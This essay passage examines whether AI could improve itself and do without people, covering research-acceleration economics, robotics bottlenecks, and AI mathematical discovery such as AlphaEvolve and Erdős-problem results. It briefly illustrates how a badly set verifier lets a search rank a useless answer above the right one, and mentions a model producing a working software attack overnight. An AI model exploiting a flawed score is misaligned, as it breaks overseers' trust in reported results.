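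A company might train a model on a set of programming tests until it passes nearly all of them and further training on those tests teaches it little. An engineer notices this and writes harder ones. The model has improved with the engineer's help, so whether this is self-improvement depends on whether the engineer counts as part of the system. To replace the engineer, the machine would have to detect when a test is no longer informative and find a better one. Salvaggio doubts that current models can do this well across different parts of their own design. Many copies of one model tend to settle on similar tasks, so he compares a closed loop to a microphone placed too near its own loudspeaker. He allows that developers might find ways to supply the missing variety.

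Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, objects more broadly in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that a system can't recursively improve itself unless it can also enhance its training, enhance its hardware and test itself exhaustively in real-world settings. He also points out that programs that improve through feedback have existed for decades. The article's recent example is A-Evolve-Training, an AI system that tried different ways of training a language model and used the results to plan its next experiments. The model's test scores rose modestly over four rounds.

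Bentley's condition is too strict if it is meant to rule out any self-improvement, since a system can find better training methods without new hardware. It is more convincing as a limit on how long improvement can continue. Better software gets more out of the same chips, but at some point the system needs more chips or better ones, and someone has to make them. Faster thinking also can't always shorten real-world testing. Driverless taxi software needs testing on real roads, and a new robot joint has to bend many thousands of times before anyone knows when it will break.

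### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor have developed these doubts into a general account of how AI spreads. They call it "AI as Normal Technology", and by "normal" they mean comparable to electricity, which was itself a large change. Narayanan gave the newest version in a July 2026 lecture, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He distinguishes four stages: better methods, useful products, early adoption, and a slow reorganisation of work. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. The large gains came when they rebuilt the factory around the assembly line, which took 40 years.

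Narayanan applies the framework to software engineering, where AI has gone furthest. People first decide what to build, then write and debug it, and then test it, fit it into customers' systems and take responsibility for it. AI is shortening the writing and debugging, but he estimates that this is only about a third of the work. By the formula above, making it instantaneous would make the whole job only 1.5 times as fast. He thinks the other two parts are, if anything, growing.

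Reliability is another obstacle. An AI agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time might always succeed on the same 70 per cent of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any of them. A company could safely give the first kind of agent the tasks it always completes, but it would have to check everything the second kind did. Narayanan's team found that over roughly two years of model releases, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. This is one reason he expects people to spend more of their time evaluating and directing machines.

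Narayanan thinks companies may achieve some form of recursive self-improvement in the lab, but he denies that it would put everyone out of work. In an earlier guide to AI as Normal Technology, he and Kapoor argued that AI can't overcome outside limits by improving its own technical design. Drug trials, for example, often take 10 to 15 years and need thousands of patients.

Their argument is stronger for the economy as a whole than for AI production. A hospital may take decades to reorganise, but a few very rich companies design most AI chips and run most of the data centres, and they have strong reasons to move faster. Their suppliers, which include mines, shipping firms and power grids, are harder to hurry.

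Narayanan and Ball also want people to stay in charge. Ball supports laws that would keep AI companies under human control, and Narayanan thinks a world in which AI owns and runs companies would already be dystopian. If such laws succeed, machines will need human permission even for work they could do alone. People would then be necessary because the law required them, which is compatible with almost any view of what machines can do.

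### "Somebody has to repair the machines"

In debates about jobs, people often answer predictions of mass unemployment by saying that somebody will have to build and repair the machines. Some past cases support this. Narayanan notes that cash machines made it cheaper to open bank branches, which still needed tellers, so teller employment grew. There are also more radiologists now than ten years ago, when a famous prediction had AI making them practically extinct within five years. In an essay by Derek Thompson, the AI researcher François Chollet says that AI can't yet do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish.

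The reply is still less reassuring about jobs than it sounds. If 1,000 technicians repair lifts and robots take over 95 per cent of the work, 50 can do the same number of repairs. The other 950 stay employed only if people want 20 times as many repairs or other work appears. Farms in rich countries have lost most of their workers over the past two centuries.

But as long as those 50 technicians are needed, the machines cannot do without people. If the technicians left and nothing could take over their work, the lifts would gradually stop working. A society could therefore have very few repair jobs and still depend completely on the people who do them.

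New machines can add to this dependence by creating new tasks. Jones and Tonetti give "repair the computer" as an example of a task that did not always exist. Their model has a fixed list of tasks, but they note that when all tasks are essential, adding one can reduce output. For example, a factory that installs a robot may need a hundred fewer workers but start to depend on the only person in town who understands the robot's software.

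None of this shows that the repairer has to be human. Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton showed that machines can in principle produce their own replacements, and one robot can repair another.

### A machine that learns the remaining tasks

Cotra's main reply to Lee is that a sufficiently general machine would not need a separate engineering project for every leftover task. She compares physical work with intellectual work, where programmers once automated arithmetic and chess separately. Later, training on a broad range of text produced models that could write code, hold conversations and answer history questions, at around the same time. She expects broad training to work similarly for mining, construction and repairs, and to cover the unwritten know-how of people such as chip workers. When something unexpected came up, a general robot could consult the textbooks, do the job badly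 at first, and improve through trial and error.

If she is right, Lee's long list of odd jobs matters less, because one machine could learn most of them. Lee largely accepts that this would follow. If companies can drop humanoid robots into a growing share of jobs, he can imagine automation reaching 100 per cent after a decade or so. He therefore treats humanoids as the thing to watch. If specialised robots improved rapidly but few humanoids were in production, he would take that as a sign that people were still essential.

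He also weakened his case about the human hand by conceding that very cheap and reliable humanoids with poor hands could still do most tasks, even if someone had to redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs. A rapid rise in their numbers would be a sign that he was wrong. The redesigned machines would require less fine touch, which he considers one of the hardest things to build. But the robots would still have to be reliable, and some tasks might remain beyond them.

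Machines can keep taking over more of a job for a long time without taking over all of it. If people do 5 per cent of a job today, and each year machines learn to do half of what people still do, people will do about 0.005 per cent of it after ten years. The job could by then be 20,000 times faster but would still need a person. Jones and Tonetti consider a similar case, in which the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and growth can still accelerate.

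But a machine can remove the dependence even if it does the last task poorly. Companies hire people for the final 1 per cent when people are cheaper or better at it. No company would use a robot that needed three days to replace a cable while a technician could do it in an hour, but if every technician disappeared, three days might be good enough. Lee's argument about costs therefore supports the claim that people will keep working alongside machines more strongly than the claim that machines couldn't manage without them. However, self-sufficiency also requires the robots to be in place, and nobody will buy the slow one while technicians stay cheaper.

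## The view that AI researchers will remove the need for human ones

Lee's last 1 per cent of physical work is partly a research problem. Someone has to invent an elbow motor that lasts, or a robot that can work out an unfamiliar repair, and so far only people have done that kind of research. Others expect AI systems to take over research, starting with AI research, and then solve the physical problems faster than people could.

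### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever, and reasoned roughly as follows:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
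3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good granted that people had more imagination than the computers of his day, but he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge (1993) quotes this forecast in *Technological Singularity*. No such machine arrived by then, but the argument doesn't depend on the date.

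A machine that surpasses people at everything intellectual must, by definition, surpass them at design, but it doesn't follow that it can design something much better than itself. Suppose the first such machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, the second scores 150, and each later generation gains half as much as the one before. The next scores would be 175 and 187.5, and no generation would ever reach 200. An intelligence explosion requires that the gains don't shrink too fast, and Good's few lines give no reason to expect that.

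Good's definition also compares the machine with individuals, but designing a modern AI chip or training a leading model takes thousands of people. A machine could outdo each of them and still achieve less than they do together, although its owner could run many copies of it. The argument covers only design, not construction. To produce a better machine, von Neumann's automaton needed a constructor as well as a better description, and Good's machine supplies only the description.

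### From research to mines and factories

Cotra does try to argue from design to construction. In Planned Obsolescence she expects AI research to pass her three thresholds first. When it reaches parity, the point where losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people, she thinks the field will in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands. Progress would then speed up so much that supremacy would soon follow. She had earlier defined full automation as the point where the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its rate of progress, which is a little beyond parity.

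She expects the resulting systems to need far less data than today's systems to learn new skills, including operating robots, mining, electrical engineering and making chips. AI production could then pass the same three thresholds, mainly by putting AI to work in enough places and building enough robots and other machinery for it to operate.

The argument depends mostly on machines learning from little data. A system that needs ten attempts to learn how to replace a pump seal can learn on the job, while one that needs ten thousand would damage many pumps first. Nobody has built a system that learns physical work as quickly as Cotra has in mind, so she is predicting what automated researchers would discover. She also thinks that software limits today's humanoid robots more than hardware does. If she is right, better software would make existing robots much more useful. But researchers would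 still have to develop better hardware and test it for a long time if Lee is right about hands and wear.

She expects companies to automate as soon as they can. The AI industry, she writes in Planned Obsolescence, is not heavily regulated, does not mainly serve consumers and likes new technology. AI companies are already trying to automate their own research, and they could take over production from any supplier that was slow to follow. By the time AI could do everything, earlier AI systems would already be in use throughout the stack, so companies could quickly replace them with the newest ones. She therefore doubts that rules, habits or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the industry by more than a couple of years.

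In his debate with Cotra, Lee questioned whether chip factories, or fabs, would have much reason to replace their staff. Doing so would save some salaries, but he wasn't sure that a fab would run much faster without people, and he assumed that machines already did most of the routine work. Cotra answered that the gain would come from having more fabs. AI companies want more chips than the manufacturer TSMC is preparing to make, and new fabs need trained workers, who are scarce. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable, but he suspected that the scarce resource was tacit knowledge.

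The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes a faster version in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He expects superintelligent systems to be limited by their lack of physical reach and to devote large resources to robotics. Car factories, which already handle similar components, would switch to making robots, much as factories switched to weapons in wartime. He thinks this could create a robot economy within months. But wartime factories had workers who could rearrange the production lines, and in his scenario people would presumably do much of that work at the start.

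### A technology that bypasses robots

Cotra also considers a route to self-sufficiency that doesn't depend on humanoid robots. Very capable AI systems in a data centre could develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves, by directing people and robots in laboratory research. She imagines that AI might eventually run inside microscopic, bacteria-like machines that reproduce within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

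Such machines would avoid Lee's problem of building up a fleet. Going from one machine to a billion takes about 30 doublings. That would take 30 years at one doubling a year, but less than four days at one every three hours, as long as the machines don't run short of materials or energy. Their surroundings would also be close to von Neumann's reservoir of ready-made parts, since carbon and oxygen are almost everywhere.

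Bacteria show that chemistry allows self-copying on this scale, but not that anyone can design a version that runs AI. Lee noted that human cells repair themselves in ways that ordinary manufacturing can't match, and he accepted that enough smart AI would probably find a way to match them. He thought it might take decades, because it could require a wholly different kind of technology. Cotra thinks that systems much smarter than the best scientists might do it far sooner, and finds it hard to justify a very low probability for this. This route therefore depends even more on invention than the one through robots, and it would need people in the laboratory until the new machines worked.

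### How much faster must the researchers be?

The first step in this view is that AI speeds up AI research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) took METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed and worked out how much AI would have to speed up researchers to produce that doubling.

Capabilities improve because companies train models with more computing power and because researchers find better software, meaning methods that get more from the same computing power. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. For the total to double from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, software must contribute three, so software progress has to be three times as fast. Cotra's own range is about 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because nobody knows exactly how large the speed-up is or how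 much of it AI caused.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas model, in which software progress depends on labour L and experiment computing E like this:

software progress = L^½ × E^½.

If E stays on its old path, software progress rises only with the square root of labour. Making it three times as fast takes nine times the labour, and making it twice as fast takes four times. More generally, if software used to account for a share s of all progress, and labour has the exponent a instead of ½, then doubling the total rate requires

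labour uplift = (1 + 1/s)^(1/a).

| Software's former share of progress | Speed-up needed in software | Labour uplift if a = 1/3 | Labour uplift if a = 1/2 | Labour uplift if a = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 4 times | 64 times | 16 times | 8 times |
| Half | 3 times | 27 times | 9 times | 5.2 times |
| Two thirds | 2.5 times | 16 times | 6.3 times | 4 times |

The same doubling could thus mean that researchers work 4 times faster or 64 times faster. The size of the doubling is also uncertain, because it comes from Anthropic's capabilities index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that this index contains more coding and agent tasks than the public one from the research group Epoch AI. If AI had raised the total rate by only half, software would have to improve twice as fast, and researchers would have to work 4 times as fast.

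The Cobb-Douglas model also assumes that extra labour can always make up for scarce computing. Under the stricter weak-link formula from Jones and Tonetti, with σ at 0.5 and equal weights, unlimited labour could at most double software progress. So if software progress did triple without a faster supply of experiment computing, experiments must be a weaker bottleneck than this formula implies. One possible reason is that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs, which the research organisation Forethought says has happened in the past. Direct attempts to measure how far labour can replace experiment computing have been inconclusive.

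Ideas also get harder to find, and faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner. Suppose research effort, which combines people and experiment computing, had to triple every year to keep software improving steadily. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and seven other economists (2026), uses roughly these figures. After six months at double speed, researchers have made an extra six months' worth of advances, and keeping up the pace takes about 1.7 times the effort. If only labour can supply it, the uplift must triple, from 4 to 12. After six months at triple speed, the uplift must rise from 9 to 81.

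Cotra allowed for this more loosely and put today's uplift at about ten, but called the figure very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve. The agreement is encouraging, but people are poor judges of uplift. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) points out that people shift towards the tasks AI helps with, including less valuable ones, so asking how long their current work would have taken without AI overstates the gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started instead from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculates that, if each line is as good as before, coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagree.

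Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. It would help more than hiring nine more people for every researcher, because large teams spend much of their time coordinating. Even this uplift wouldn't show that AI research had reached adequacy.

### When the loop feeds itself

Researchers who work ten times faster may produce AI that makes them faster still. Whether progress then speeds up by itself depends on how much each gain adds to the next. If every doubling of capability takes a year, growth is exponential. If each takes half as long as the one before, the doublings take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and infinitely many would fit into two years. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call continued growth of this kind a strong assumption. In finite systems, something usually slows the growth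 and the curve becomes S-shaped, but they don't know when that would happen with AI research.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress could accelerate with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training computing. In their model it can if

r × e × c > 1.

Here r is the percentage by which software efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent. They estimate r at about 1, because effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The number c is how strongly capability responds to software efficiency. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and put c at about 6.5, so a 1 per cent gain in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points. The remaining number, e, is the proportional rise in research effort from one extra point, and is the hardest to measure.

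If r is 1 and c is 6.5, the loop sustains itself when e is above about 15 per cent. For example, a 1 per cent gain in software efficiency adds 0.065 points. If e is 15 per cent a point, that gives about 1 per cent more research effort, which in time makes software another 1 per cent more efficient.

To estimate the actual figure, the economists compared two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift from a newer model, Mythos Preview. Each point therefore corresponds to an uplift of roughly 9 per cent, since 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. At that rate, a 1 per cent gain in software would lead to a further gain of about 0.6 per cent, then 0.35 per cent, and so on until the feedback died out, for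 a total of about 2.4 per cent.

The economists acknowledge that their calculation is rough. Its weakest part is the fourfold figure, which they think is very likely too high. Redwood Research complains in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that Anthropic published almost nothing about how it ran the survey. A lower figure would put the loop further below the threshold.

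Cotra's tenfold uplift doesn't contradict this result, because labour is only part of research effort. In her model, ten times the labour gives about 3.2 times the effort, which is a rise of only about 7.5 per cent a point when spread over the same 16 points. But an average over 16 points may not show a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. In a METR (2026) note, two of the nine economists say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

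Whether AI research crosses the threshold is a separate question from whether it still needs people. Machines could take over all of the research and still make slower and slower progress as ideas got harder to find, in which case there would be no explosion. Progress could also accelerate while people still chose the goals. Burtsev (2026) makes this second possibility explicit in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* by treating people as part of the system that improves.

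He defines a reproduction number R, like the one for an epidemic, which compares how strongly a gain feeds into further research with how quickly research gets harder. As in the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the threshold is 1, and above it gains grow from one generation of AI to the next. He shows that fast progress doesn't by itself mean R is above 1, because a company can also go faster by buying more chips or hiring more people. The doubling at Anthropic is therefore not enough to establish whether the loop sustains itself.

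### Waiting for chips and running out of easy gains

Training a new model can take months, and faster thinking doesn't remove the wait. In Burtsev's model, when research itself is extremely fast, the time a gain takes to double approaches

T × ln 2 / ln R,

where T is the delay before an improvement comes back as better research. If R is 1.5 and T is six months, the doubling time is about ten months. Forethought's answer is that better software could shorten training runs as well. If it cut T to one month, the doubling time would fall to less than two months.

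More efficient software may also need larger training runs to have much effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that improvements in methods have been greater for large models than for small ones. If this is generally true, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would eventually run out of improvements and depend on the people who make more chips. But the pattern may exist only because companies have been building ever larger models and had little reason to look for methods that work well on small ones. AI researchers who couldn't get more chips would have more reason to look for such methods.

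The easy gains may also run out because of Amdahl's law. If AI can improve only one of two training processes that take equal amounts of computing, training can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to come in spurts, speeding up and then slowing when the remaining process becomes the bottleneck. They also cite an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but almost stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human researchers kept producing gains.

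Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024) lists limited computing power for experiments, the need for human help and new ideas getting harder to find as possible bottlenecks, but concludes that none would definitively slow progress. The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The economists don't think the case for any one bottleneck is overwhelming, but several moderate bottlenecks can together keep the loop below its threshold.

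But better AI also earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues add such loops to their model and find that the loops could carry the system over the threshold even if software alone could not. However, they expect these loops to be slower, and for now people make the chips.

A self-sustaining loop could also remain confined to software. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter in the wider economy, and think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate soon. Programs can check each other's code and measure its speed in minutes, but finding out whether a robot can keep a mine running takes much longer. AI systems might therefore become very good at making AI more efficient without learning to do physical work. Cunningham and colleagues allow that an AI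 system searching for better test scores might find a way to learn from very little data. Cotra's chain depends on that discovery, which would probably require an idea that is new to human researchers too.

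## Does AI already invent?

AI systems have begun to solve mathematical problems that people could not solve for decades, and Google schedules work in its data centres with a rule that an AI system found. In almost every known case, people chose the problem and supplied the test for a good answer. Invention in the full sense includes both of those jobs, so AI can already do one part of inventing, and the dispute is about the other parts.

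### What would count as inventing

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as the first camera phone did. Exploratory creativity searches within an accepted set of ideas and rules, as when an engineer finds a better shape for a vacuum tube. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that made no sense before. Non-Euclidean geometry, for example, came from giving up one of Euclid's assumptions. Boden also pointed out that an idea can be new to the person who has it without being new to the world. A pupil who works out Pythagoras's theorem alone has been creative, even though the theorem is already known.

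The test for inventiveness in patent law doesn't depend on how an idea came about. Under the European Patent Convention, an invention involves an inventive step if it would not have been obvious to a person skilled in the art, an imaginary specialist who knows everything public in the field but has only ordinary ability. American law has a similar rule and adds that the way somebody made an invention doesn't count against it. A drug that a chemist finds by testing 10,000 compounds can pass as easily as one that came from sudden insight, and so can a drug that an AI system finds. But better tools arguably raise the standard, because a certain kind of circuit starts to look obvious once every specialist has software that can find one overnight.

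Courts have mostly refused to let a machine be the named inventor, for reasons that have little to do with what machines can do. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light, and named his AI system DABUS as the inventor. The European Patent Office, a US federal appeals court (2022) and the UK Supreme Court (2023) turned him down because their laws require the inventor to be a person. The British judges stressed that they were interpreting a statute, and they assumed that Thaler's account of DABUS inventing independently was true. South Africa granted him a patent in 2021, but its patent office doesn't check for an inventive step.

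In April 2026, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman proposed ten criteria for autonomous mathematical discovery that cover the process, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*. The system should propose and prove theorems, and distinguish a new theorem from an easy consequence of what it already knows. It should also propose new definitions and plan a programme of research. It should pick out a few of its results as interesting and give reasons, and an independent test, such as human judgement, should confirm the choice. It should keep making new discoveries when it adds earlier ones to its knowledge and starts again. The system only has to go beyond its own starting knowledge, so one that rediscovered known mathematics could pass.

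In April, one group of researchers saw no generally accepted case of an AI system making a mathematical discovery on its own, except in narrow areas where a program searches a space that people have fixed in advance. They also had three AI models rate several discovery systems against a set of criteria. Asked whether Google's AlphaEvolve proposes new definitions, Claude Opus 4.6 answered no, Gemini 3.1 Pro yes and ChatGPT 5.4 Pro partly. This disagreement means that either the criterion is hard to apply or the models are poor judges.

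Zeng (2026), in *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?*, also requires more than new and useful output. His ten requirements include that the machine identify what is wrong with a situation, observe the effects of its own changes, and redefine the problem in light of them. These are reasonable things to ask of an inventor. He also requires that the machine fit well into human life, which is desirable but isn't part of being able to invent, since a machine could design an excellent weapon without meeting that requirement.

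### How a propose-and-test system works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, combines a language model that proposes programs with a verifier that scores them. A verifier is any test that tells a system whether its proposed solution works. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain the method with a puzzle: join 50 points with as many lines as possible, without making any triangle or any loop of four lines. The process goes roughly like this:

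1. A person describes the problem, writes a simple starting program and usually also writes the verifier. Here the verifier counts the lines and subtracts a penalty for every triangle or four-line loop.
2. The language model reads some of the better programs so far and writes altered versions of them.
3. The verifier runs each new program and scores the result.
4. The programs with higher scores become the starting material for the next round.

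This resembles natural selection, except that the changes aren't random. The model was trained on a great deal of code and mathematics, so its changes have some chance of working.

Searching among programs often works better than changing the drawing directly, one line at a time, because many good mathematical objects have a short description, while most of the mediocre ones in which a search gets stuck do not. For harder problems, AlphaEvolve writes programs that themselves search for an answer, each within a time limit such as 100 seconds. The language model is slow and expensive to run, but one call to it can produce a program that checks millions of candidates with little computing. On one fairly simple problem, Georgiev and colleagues beat the best published result for a few dollars with a cheap model. They also found that using only the best models could work less well than occasionally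 including cheaper ones, perhaps because the weaker models' odd suggestions added variety.

The result depends on how the verifier scores each drawing. The best answer to the puzzle has 175 lines and no forbidden triangles or four-line loops, so it scores 175. Suppose the person who wrote the verifier had set the penalty too low, at a thousandth of a point for each triangle or loop. Joining every point to every other would then score about 515, from 1,225 lines minus the penalties for 19,600 triangles and 690,900 loops. The system would quickly find this useless drawing and rank it above the right answer.

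Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system of that name matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent of more than 50 open mathematical problems and improved on it in about 20 per cent. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. Georgiev and colleagues later tested it on 67 problems, and it again mostly rediscovered known solutions and sometimes improved on them. In one case AlphaEvolve found a general construction, a second AI system proved it correct, and a third turned the proof into a form a computer could check. But AlphaEvolve sometimes does poorly on problems without a score that improves gradually, and experts could probably have matched some of its improvements with ordinary methods.

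AlphaEvolve has also reduced the computing needed to run and train Google's own AI. Its scheduling rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication inside Gemini, Google's family of language models, which made that calculation 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. By Amdahl's law, the calculation must have taken only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version could have saved only about 5 per cent. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, this is a small case of weak recursion. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) adds that the system took two days to find better rules for managing stored data, a task that had taken people months. All of these performance figures come from Google, which makes the system.

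People still have to set up the problems, which can take hours or months. Georgiev and colleagues say that setting up a problem took them a few hours on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions. Both accounts can be true, because starting a run takes only a few hours if one already knows how to score an answer, but working out what to score can be most of the research.

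### Open problems in 2026

AlphaEvolve suits problems whose answer is an object that a program can score, but most open problems in mathematics require a proof. AI systems began to produce important proofs in 2026. In May, OpenAI announced that one of its systems had disproved the unit distance conjecture of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. He had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n.

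In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he said he had found using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The conjecture says roughly that if a map built from polynomials can be reversed near every point, it can be reversed as a whole. A counterexample is easy to check, even though it may have been very hard to find, because a computer can confirm that the map is reversible near every point and that it sends two different points to the same place. On 1 August OpenAI reported ten further results from its Astra model, which it had not yet released.

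Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls such results an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to that problem before. Within days, related techniques solved other important problems. In Boden's terms, this looks like combinational creativity, and the quick reuse suggests the combination was valuable.

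Announcements are poor evidence of how often AI succeeds. The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that companies announce their successes and not their failures. They also often leave out what the attempts cost and how much mathematicians helped, and it can be unclear how much of a solution had already been published. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success but did not disclose how many. Once a success is announced, other people also know which problem is worth trying. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a report that two other models could prove one of Astra's results in an ordinary chat window once people knew to ask. He thinks the barrier to a result is often just asking the right question. If so, whoever chooses the questions contributes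 more than the short prompt suggests.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a test that avoids most of these problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, picked the 68 most interesting and difficult conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. A solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Every model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with no human help and a limit of $300 and 72 hours, so a complete run costs at most $20,400.

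The model must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It works in a sealed environment with no internet connection. A separate program checks each submission and rejects proofs that address a slightly different statement or assume what they should prove. Of the five models in the first test, GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures (3 per cent) and the other four solved none.

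The score may understate the models' mathematical ability. A model can find a correct argument and then run out of money while translating it into Lean, especially if the argument relies on standard results not yet in Lean's library. Models also do much better on less famous problems. In the second round of First Proof, human referees passed at least one AI solution for seven of ten research problems. But the people who set those problems already knew short proofs for them.

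Two out of 68 was also soon out of date as a measure of what AI can do with more resources. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October. Many of the solutions came at once that month, when OpenAI released more than 700 proofs. Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality before. The 17 include solutions by anyone with any budget, so they are not a benchmark score. But they suggest that the $300 limit, or the models available in August, kept the first result low.

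How much one can trust each result in OpenAI's release depends on whether it has a Lean proof or only a paper. Epoch AI links to both. A Lean proof settles whether the result is correct, provided the Lean statement matches the mathematical question. If there is only a paper, mathematicians have to check the argument themselves.

A theorem verified in Lean may still not be worth having. Adamczewski and Bloom note that many of the Erdős problems that AI solved earlier were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. They call the solutions to the unit distance problem and two other famous problems a watershed. Even with these solutions, experts may need time to tell an important new idea from a repackaged old one.

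### Who had the idea?

AI has produced some results for people who could hardly have found them themselves. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) recounts that an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician got a result on the Riemann hypothesis by telling Claude to "take a real stab" at it and leaving the mathematical choices to the model. Anthropic says that engineers with no security training asked a model to find weaknesses in software overnight and had a working attack by morning. Such cases count against Lovelace's idea that anything new in a machine's output must come from the people who gave the orders. METR cautions that a simple prompt can hide expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model or checking the solution, although the Riemann hypothesis was already a well-known problem.

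In biology, experiments are slow and many people contribute to each result, so credit is harder to divide. Suppose that biologists study an enzyme for years and share their findings with an AI model, which then suggests how the enzyme works. The biologists chose the problem, and they may have recognised much of the answer before they used the model. To judge the model's share, one would need to know exactly what they gave it and what it added. Confirming that the explanation is correct wouldn't settle this, because an explanation, like a mathematical proof, can be tested without knowing who thought of it.

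### Has discovery sped up?

If AI were inventing on a large scale, the rate of discovery should rise, whoever gets the credit. METR compared public records from before and after January 2026 in computer security, mathematics and algorithmic improvement. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

The clearest change was in the number of security weaknesses that people reported in widely used software.

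| Software | Weaknesses reported in all of 2025 | Reported in 2026, up to the date given |
|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) |

AI found at least 18 of the 39 weaknesses in OpenSSL, but only 1.3 per cent of Microsoft's reports mention AI, so the cause of the rise in Microsoft's reports is less certain. Many of the newly found weaknesses are also minor. The number of weaknesses that attackers are known to have used has grown much more slowly than the number reported.

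METR thinks there has probably been some acceleration in mathematics, but calls the evidence weak. In 2026, AI solved three problems from well-known older lists. Problems on one of those lists, by the mathematician Ben Green, had previously been solved at a rate of just under two a year. Monthly submissions in combinatorics to the preprint server arXiv roughly doubled between January and July, but more papers need not mean more discoveries. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) examined arXiv papers up to June and found that they did not contain more theorems or figures than before, and that errors in theorems had not become rarer. The fastest growth was in papers about AI.

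METR looked at seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms, including a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and the chess program Stockfish, and found no clear acceleration. This is surprising because AlphaEvolve does the same kind of work, improving a program against a score. AI systems contributed five improvements to the training contest, but these account for a fairly small share of its progress. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013 and shows no sign of speeding up.

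METR suggests that people may have spent far more on AI for finding security holes, that the tasks may differ in difficulty, that companies may keep their best algorithms secret, or that some of the data is poor. Secrecy could well explain the missing gains in AI training, but it is a weaker explanation for chess, since few companies have much reason to hide a better chess program. People may also have already searched these areas hard, with the help of a fast, automatic test, and found most of the easy gains, whereas no one had closely read large amounts of old software.

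### A vocabulary and a verifier from outside

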